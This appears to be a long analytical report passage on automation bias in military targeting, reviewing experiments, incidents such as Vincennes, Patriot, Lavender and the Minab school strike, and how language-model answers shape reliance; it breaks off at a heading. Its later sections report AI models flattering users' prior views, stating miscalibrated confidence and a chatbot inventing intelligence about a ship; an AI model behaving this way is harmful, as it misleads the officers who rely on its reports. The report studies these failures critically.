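The task was also much simpler than most targeting work. Participants compared a picture with a guide to wing taper, wing tips and tail shape, and in the rounds that count, the picture contained the answer. The advice was a single line identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy. It included no explanation and didn't come from a language model. The experiment, like others of its design, couldn't measure omission errors. The task is closest to the work of an air-defence crew with a radar label and a few seconds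 to decide, and very different from that of an analyst reading six intelligence reports.

### When people cannot check the answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference among civilians in a simulated drone war. Participants saw a series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After a robot gave its assessment, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

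The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they still reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory with 135 people and in 67.3% of cases online with 423. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% in the trials where the robot disagreed. People who reversed their answers had been less sure of their first answers than people who kept them.

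These rates aren't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point regression also includes trials in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. More importantly, the drone participants could no longer check the mark, so they had to choose between an uncertain memory and an adviser that sounded competent. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. But an officer who receives a written summary without the imagery is arguably in a similar position, and would be more likely to defer than a cadet with the picture on the screen.

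### Redirecting missiles in flight

A much older experiment came closer to a real targeting decision. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, for instance towards an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so the operators would need software. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked how much of the redirection decision that software should make.

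The participants were 64 engineering students who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a test on the symbols. Each received a printed table that listed missiles down the side and targets along the top and showed how long remained to redirect each missile. In one trial the table contained only this information. In another, circles next to the possible missiles showed how well an algorithm rated each one for the new target, with a black circle for the best. For half of the students, intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account made its top choice wrong.

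The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a right one, and they took no longer to decide. If they had noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it, they might have slowed down.

The difference in accuracy between students given good and bad advice doesn't by itself show automation bias, because good advice should improve accuracy even if nobody relies on the aid too much. Evidence of automation bias would be that students given bad advice did worse than they would have done without any. The wrong-advice problem may also have been harder in itself, because it involved an extra piece of intelligence. With one aided trial per student, there isn't enough data to separate these effects, and Cummings and Guerlain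 acknowledge that their result doesn't establish cause and effect.

They nevertheless acted on it in their next prototype, which found the missiles that could reach the target in time but did not recommend one. Filtering 128 missiles by fuel and warhead follows fixed rules and would overwhelm a person. Choosing among the remaining missiles can depend on information that only the operator has, such as a warning that another target is about to appear. They left open whether to add recommendations later, once they knew more about how operators decided. Current software that proposes pairing a target with a weapon makes the recommendation that they left out.

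### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has surveyed people much closer to real command. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. The survey received nearly 100 usable responses, according to Lushenko's Modern War Institute article *Trust but Verify*.

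Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in the technology in each one. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Heavy civilian casualties had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes.

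Lushenko takes this as evidence against the idea that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. It shows that senior officers have standards for the technology they would accept. But the descriptions told them how precise the system was and how many people had died. An officer approving a strike doesn't yet know the death toll and often won't know the system's precision. An officer who sincerely refuses to trust inaccurate systems can still approve a wrong recommendation from one, because nothing on the screen shows that the recommendation is wrong.

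The West Point data also suggest that attitudes are an unreliable guide to behaviour. The cadets doubted that AI was more accurate than people, but they changed their answers about as often in response to an AI as to a human analyst. In the regression, general attitudes to AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets seemed more cautious, but they had different training and were deciding whether to change an answer, not rating imaginary systems. The surveys are better evidence about which systems officers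 will agree to use than about how carefully they will check them.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

The tasks so far have all had a right answer, but some targeting decisions don't, especially when a commander has to weigh the safety of soldiers against that of civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such decisions with 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

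At the end, each cadet considered an imaginary war in which millions would die and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the robot and human advisers were almost equally persuasive (49% and 48%). The adviser next recommended the opposite, sacrificing the soldiers to protect the civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 ended with their original answer.

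This result differs from automation bias as researchers usually measure it, because no option was wrong and the robot had no more influence than a person. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the change may reflect being asked again. Still, a written recommendation with no new facts about the situation shifted many of the cadets' answers. A commander judging proportionality might likewise give a different answer depending on which consideration the software put first.

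### What nobody has tested

Kahn and colleagues describe their May 2026 study, whose participants were students, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment with serving targeting officers, intelligence analysts or a working command staff, though armed forces may have run such tests privately. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants, other branches of the military and officers in mid-career or later. They also suggest testing teams, where a standing procedure might require people to trust the software more than they should.

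Experience could reduce automation bias or increase it. An analyst who has spent ten years looking at imagery should spot a wrong label sooner than a student, but may also have seen the software get thousands of labels right and so trust it more.

None of these experiments had military participants check a language model's summary against its source reports, or look for a target that the software had failed to flag. The experiments also did not follow a headquarters through weeks of approvals, with several people relying on one another's checks and new files arriving before they had finished the old ones.

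The aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than any armed force would knowingly accept. Their advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments and random in the drone experiments. People seem to check less when an aid is consistently accurate, but testing such an aid would take far more trials. The cadets' error rate came from about 258 trials with wrong advice. If the aid were wrong only 1% of the time, researchers would need nearly 26,000 trials to collect as many.

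## Incidents in which operators trusted or overruled a machine

Real incidents involve trained crews, systems that are usually right, and lives at stake, all of which the experiments lack. But researchers did not introduce the errors deliberately, and no comparison crew faced the same situation without the software. Investigators have to work backwards from a bad decision, and it is easy to blame automation bias once they know that the machine was wrong.

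To show automation bias, an investigator would have to establish that the aid gave wrong advice or failed to give an alert, and that the operators had contrary evidence or could reasonably have found it. The investigator would also have to show that the operators had the time and authority to act on that evidence, and that they would probably have decided better without the aid. If nobody could have known that a record was wrong, the problem is bad data. If nobody was assigned to check it, the problem is bad procedure. If commanders knew roughly how often the system erred and accepted that error rate, the errors follow from their policy. An incident can have more than one of these causes.

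### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to operators. Writers often cite the case as an example of too much faith in a computer. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), wrote that the system displayed the airliner with a symbol for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data.

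The US military's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found nearly the opposite. His team had the ship's data tapes, which showed the aircraft in its assigned air corridor, broadcasting a civilian identification code and climbing continuously from take-off until the missiles hit. In the control room, though, one operator reported a military code associated with F-14s, and others then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

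The crew applied the F-14 label. Fogarty thought the military code probably appeared because an operator had pointed a separate identification display at Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and hadn't moved it as the airliner flew away. The display could then have picked up a genuine military signal from another aircraft on the ground. Fogarty found no such explanation for the reported descent. The crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats and knew that Iran had F-14s at the airport, and Fogarty thought that under stress they had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

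Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if the system had been the only source of information. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and relied on what other people called out, so this was not automation bias. It wasn't quite algorithm aversion either, because Aegis supplied measurements and made no recommendation for the crew to reject.

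The display made their mistake easier to make. The large screens in the control room didn't show altitude, so an operator had to call it up on a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have also suggested that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have got correct information about the wrong plane. If that is what happened, the interface, rather than the operators' expectations, explains much of the error.

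### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a better example of people trusting a machine that was wrong. Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

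In the Tornado case, the software classified the returning jet as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the battery had queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

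This crew made a commission error, but they had very little information with which to contradict the software. The British investigators also criticised Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles, which were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wrote in 2005 that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It is hard to call a crew biased for following its training under those conditions, and the Army, more than the crew, relied too much on the system.

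The task force also put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. Suppose the software mistakes only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile and never misses a real one. It would then raise about four false alarms for each true one. A crew correctly told that the software was 99.9% accurate on friendly aircraft might not guess that most of its alarms were wrong.

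The F/A-18 case involved even less human judgement. After the Tornado loss, commanders had kept Patriot launchers on standby to give people more control. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes how interference between radars probably produced a false missile track on 2 April. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. Nobody had accepted a recommendation to shoot, and the officer had not meant to authorise an attack, so the failure was one of procedure and design.

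### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation "Lavender", which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

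The officers said staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved it for general use. If that accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking a target's sex would have removed the women from the list but hardly any of the men the software had wrongly marked.

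The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, and that the supposed system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The first denial is difficult to accept, because the *Guardian* soon reported on footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find new members of Hamas, though the officer also said that people made the decisions. The statement about directives may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether analysts followed them.

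Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted, rather than analysts mindlessly obeying a machine. The commanders could still have knowingly accepted a high rate of error. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which also suggests that the officers' superiors made many of the important choices.

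Abraham's sources describe the 20-second check as a policy, which would have left analysts no real opportunity to use their judgement. If the military is right that they had this opportunity, assessing their judgement would require knowing how often they rejected a wrong name. A log of how long each analyst spent on a file, which documents they opened and which names they rejected would do much to settle the dispute, but the Israeli military has published no such record.

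### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base and was still inside the same walled compound. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children. Weapons hit at least five buildings in the compound. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawks hit the school, but the Associated Press could not confirm the number.

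Reports in March, including those by Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the number of dead at 175 or more, and Iranian state media settled on 168. The monitoring group Airwars later spent months checking identities. According to the Associated Press, it named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. This count is the most reliable because it rests on named people, and it suggests the early figure of 175 was too high.

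Turse reported that in March, within two weeks of the strike, an early Pentagon finding attributed it to an American "targeting error". Central Command, the headquarters running the war, would not comment on whether AI had been involved. Anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more likely. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *Times* report, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command.

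Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quoted sources who were more definite. They said that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, or had failed to put public information about the school into the database. They also said that planners would have chosen a fixed site like this one well in advance, probably from a list built over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But these sources, who included former officers, were describing normal practice and didn't know whether it had been followed at Minab. Democracy Now! reported that by the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

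The next disclosure, in June, was that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

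American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Two days before Bloomberg's report on the note, President Trump said that it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*).

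In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months, and that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

In September, Bloomberg published the account that bears most directly on automation bias, and Torpey summarises it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some users had expected it to flag out-of-date records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system had returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours had taken minutes. The officials also blamed bad intelligence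 and old satellite imagery.

### What over-reliance would mean at Minab

The officials quoted in March and those quoted in September may both be right. The false label was in American databases years before the war, so AI probably did not introduce it. The over-reliance that the September officials described came later, when staff had a last chance to catch the mistake. Headlines that framed the blame as a choice between humans and AI confused the source of the error with the failure to catch it.

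If staff didn't check the age of the records because they expected Maven to warn them, and no warning came, they made an omission error. Skitka's students made the same kind of error, but their aid was supposed to alert them to the events they missed. Maven apparently had no function for flagging old records, so its users would have been relying on a warning it could not give.

Evidence that the site was a school was easy to find. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. According to Torpey, builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after those changes, so its age can't fully explain why nobody saw a school in it.

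The case for automation bias is weakened by uncertainty over whether staff would have done better without Maven. Reviewers had looked at the building several times and left the label in place, and nothing suggests that Maven caused those earlier failures. The officials also spoke only of "some users", and Torpey does not say whether they handled the Minab file. On present evidence, over-reliance probably removed one chance to catch the error, but we would need the logs to judge how good that chance was.

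There are other explanations for why nobody caught it. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day's strikes left less time for additional confirmation. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly said that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If reviewers had no time to check, calling them biased would understate the responsibility of whoever set the pace.

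The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. Torpey reports that its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places, which staff already knew were out of date. A Lawfare article on the Pentagon's abandoned civilian-harm practices gives the most weight to these cuts, arguing that the strike looks like the sort of error those practices were meant to prevent. This explanation fits well with over-reliance, since someone with no specialist to ask is more likely to hope that the software has checked.

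Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned in March about "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs". But in June he held the command responsible, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Palantir's reply and the changes that followed

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing showed the company's software to be at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies." Two people who knew its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. On the evidence so far, Palantir has a fair point about the label. It is less clear what the company told users about Maven's limits, or whether the screen showed how old a record was.

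After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists the main ones:

- Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies.
- It helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or a civilian use.
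- Analysts get more material from public sources about civilian activity near a target.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike.

A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Maven now does roughly what some of its users had wrongly assumed it did before. This should prevent some errors, but it also gives staff a better reason to treat a file without a warning as safe. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. Users need to know how often the new check misses stale records, but neither Palantir nor Central Command has published a figure.

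The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 22 September 2026, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Admiral Cooper gave the most direct official acknowledgement when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. UN investigators have accused the United States of a war crime, which raises the separate question of who is accountable for the strike.

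### Whether a language model contributed

No public source ties a language model to the error at Minab. The wrong label predated Maven's first language model by years. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target. Claude had not drawn up target lists, according to a source close to Anthropic in Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, though that source had an obvious interest in saying so.

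Claude may still have made a smaller contribution. It was part of Maven at the time, and Albergotti describes its job as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder cites earlier reports of a much larger role, in which Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, which contradicts the account given to Channel 4. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the Minab site, but in Torpey's account they did not say which part of Maven produced the recommendation. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as only one of six baseline capabilities, alongside computer vision and target management. A language model might have summarised the file without identifying the school, or might not have processed the file at all.

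In another case from the same war, a chatbot did produce the error. This was the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen described, which spread through the US military in the spring. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter's retelling of the CNN story, says that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

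The analyst made a clear commission error by assuming that the underlying intercepts existed. The officers who later received the report are harder to judge, because it looked ordinary and they may not have known that a chatbot had written any of it. They relied on the analyst and on the report's format. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation, after someone went back to the evidence. Two of CNN's sources said aircraft were already in the air. Human review worked, but only just, and after several earlier readers had passed the report on.

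### Maven in Somalia

Individual cases can't show whether AI makes civilian casualties more or less common overall. Airwars tried to find out by studying Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes that local or official sources attributed to the United States. The records give a minimum number of civilian deaths for each strike. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the main figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

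| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to somewhat over 30 in 153, a difference that chance alone could produce.

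Software that finds targets faster could explain the increase in strikes, but so could looser rules, which took effect at almost the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Maven arrived nine months later. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2025), in an article about a later strike, said that attacks in Somalia had tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules, and did not cite Maven as a cause.

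Later strike counts also suggest that policy was the main cause. Task & Purpose, using Airwars' figures, counts 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Biden's. Maven spread through the US military in the Biden years, while strikes in Somalia fell by about three-quarters.

Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events, but the comparison can't show that Maven caused the deaths. Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and reasonably draws a narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures can't rule out a benefit either, because strikes under the new rules might have killed even more people without the software. A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but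 the military did not use Maven, or would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not.

A strike that Maven clearly influenced is not necessarily a case of automation bias. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in which the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the mistake was deciding that they were a threat, and this would be automation bias only if the commander had treated the detection as evidence of a threat.

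Even the Pentagon may be unable to compare strikes made with and without Maven. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported that when Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to particular strikes, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing". Without a record of which strikes used the software, the military can't calculate the software's error rate, let alone how often officers caught its errors.

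## How a language model's answers affect reliance

A language model gives the operator several paragraphs to assess, whereas a radar label or a face-match score gives one short claim to accept or reject. The model's mistake may be a single clause in the middle of its answer. The operator can also ask it almost anything. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that addressing a system in ordinary language encourages people to treat it like a human companion and to use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

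According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), an Anthropic official had a similar worry about Claude, chiefly that the company had not validated the model for compiling targeting lists, and the company had no way of knowing how the military used it. Anthropic had therefore not established whether Claude was good or bad at the task.

### Fluent errors

A language model's errors read like the rest of its text, whereas older software often fails in obvious ways, such as an empty field or an impossible coordinate. In a research note published by the CIA (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that analysts may give a model's text too much weight because it sounds authoritative. Pfaff offers no data, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it covers.

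Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to testing whether a conversation with a language model sways people more than a bare label does. Their participants, who were not military, answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In one of the four experiments, some participants saw only a line such as "The correct answer is: A", which is similar to a radar label. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the single line. In another experiment, participants trusted the model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

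A conversation also gives the model a chance to answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of polished prose. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary study got only 47% of them right, so many participants may have been guessing.

The more worrying result for targeting is that, without feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded participants more often (48% of the time) than a consistently right one (38%). When participants learned after each conversation whether they had got the answer right, they trusted the right model 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Targeting staff rarely get this kind of feedback, because damage assessment usually shows whether the missile hit the building but not whether the building was a depot.

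### Stated confidence

Testers can check a match score by comparing it with results. About 90% of the labels with a score of 90% should turn out to be right. A language model can also write "9 out of 10" or "almost certainly", but it generates those words in the same way as the rest of its answer, and they may not match how often it is right.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer products on Indian contract law. The high-confidence error rate, its measure of confident mistakes, was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, and it often applied rules that later amendments had changed, which is the legal equivalent of using an out-of-date target record.

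These rates are weak evidence of how often a military system would be wrong. But the gap between products suggests that an officer can't assume "very confident" means the same thing after a model change like the one in Maven.

The standard wording of military intelligence reports could make the problem worse. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes a NATO scale that runs from "very likely" to "very unlikely", with a separate scale for the analyst's confidence in that judgement. Commanders learn to read those phrases as an analyst's assessment, but a model can produce them when nobody has made an assessment.

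### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. An image classifier gives a building the same score whatever the analyst hopes to find, but a language model may answer "What is this building?" differently from "What supports our assessment that this is a command post?" Staff completing a target nomination would more naturally ask the second question.

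*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading consumer models of September 2026. Every model gave more considerations in favour of a person's initial leaning than against it. The test found no trend over time towards models doing this more or less.

The degree of sycophancy varies a great deal, though. In the tests that *FIGS* (2026) describes, 251 of 390 transcripts from Gemini 3.8 Flash showed sycophancy under the ordinary instructions, 81 of them at the most severe level. GPT-6 Astra had 12 at that level. An instruction to be factual cut Gemini's total from 251 to 29, but it also raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% in conversations that called for some validation of the user. That trade is probably a good one for a targeting staff, though it would be a poor one for a counselling service.

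Defense One quotes a Princeton study from February 2026, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected users like confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl argues that if software misreads a disabled civilian's way of walking as a threat, an officer who already expects a threat is unlikely to notice the error. Greipl is not writing specifically about language models, but a model whose answers favour the officer's expectations would produce more errors of this kind.

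### What a summary leaves out

Checking every sentence in a summary does not reveal what the summary left out. Summaries therefore make omission errors more likely, especially when the reader assumes that anything important would have been included.

Nitzl and colleagues studied deepCOM, a German intelligence tool that uses a language model for search and summaries. It turned each paragraph of a report into one sentence, mainly by dropping parts of the original sentences, and so cut reports to between a third and a half of their length. The researchers thought the summaries generally worked very well, although some settings let in too much knowledge from the model's training. Users rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for suitability, higher than deepCOM's search. But this kind of shortening can easily drop phrases such as "as of March" or "according to one informant", which a targeting officer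 may need more than the rest of the sentence.

Both people and language models leave things out when they summarise. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) cites research in which several models summarised news articles about as well as human writers. It also warns that invented content in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if senior officers acted on it. A reviewer can ask the staff officer who wrote a summary what they left out and why. A model will also answer that question, but its answer is new text and may not describe how it made the summary.

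The German tool also had trouble reporting that there was nothing to find. The researchers included two trick questions, one of which asked which other nations had taken part in an American air strike when none had. The tool answered both wrongly because it always found a passage that could pass for an answer. This weakness matters because the correct answer to "What evidence is there of military use?" is sometimes "none", though current models may handle such questions better.

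### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from the most likely options, so the same question can produce different answers. Small changes in the wording or in the order of the documents can also change the answer. Two analysts with identical files might get different rankings of the same ten targets, each with a convincing justification. Answers do not always vary, however. deepCOM gave matching answers to two differently worded questions about one air strike, and it sometimes took answers directly from its documents.

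*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. This is only indirect evidence about answers that differ between attempts, but it suggests that asking once is risky, because an officer who sees a single ranking cannot tell whether the next attempt would put the top target seventh.

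### Explanations

Officers can ask a language model for its reasons. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that Palantir advertises a product function that lets users ask about the system's outputs in plain English. But a model's explanation is also generated text, so it may give good reasons for a conclusion without describing how the model reached it. The "reasoning" that leading companies display is usually a summary of text the model produced before answering, and researchers have found that this text does not always reflect the underlying computation.

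*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. The study randomly assigned high-school graduates to five groups of 25 and showed each person eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Readers can calculate the middle column of the table from the published accuracy figures.

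| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only weakly. Most of the extra answers people accepted were right. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of two or five points could easily be due to chance, as could the six-point advantage of seeing both sides. It is safer to conclude that people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even with the best explanations.

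### Professionals who received wrong advice

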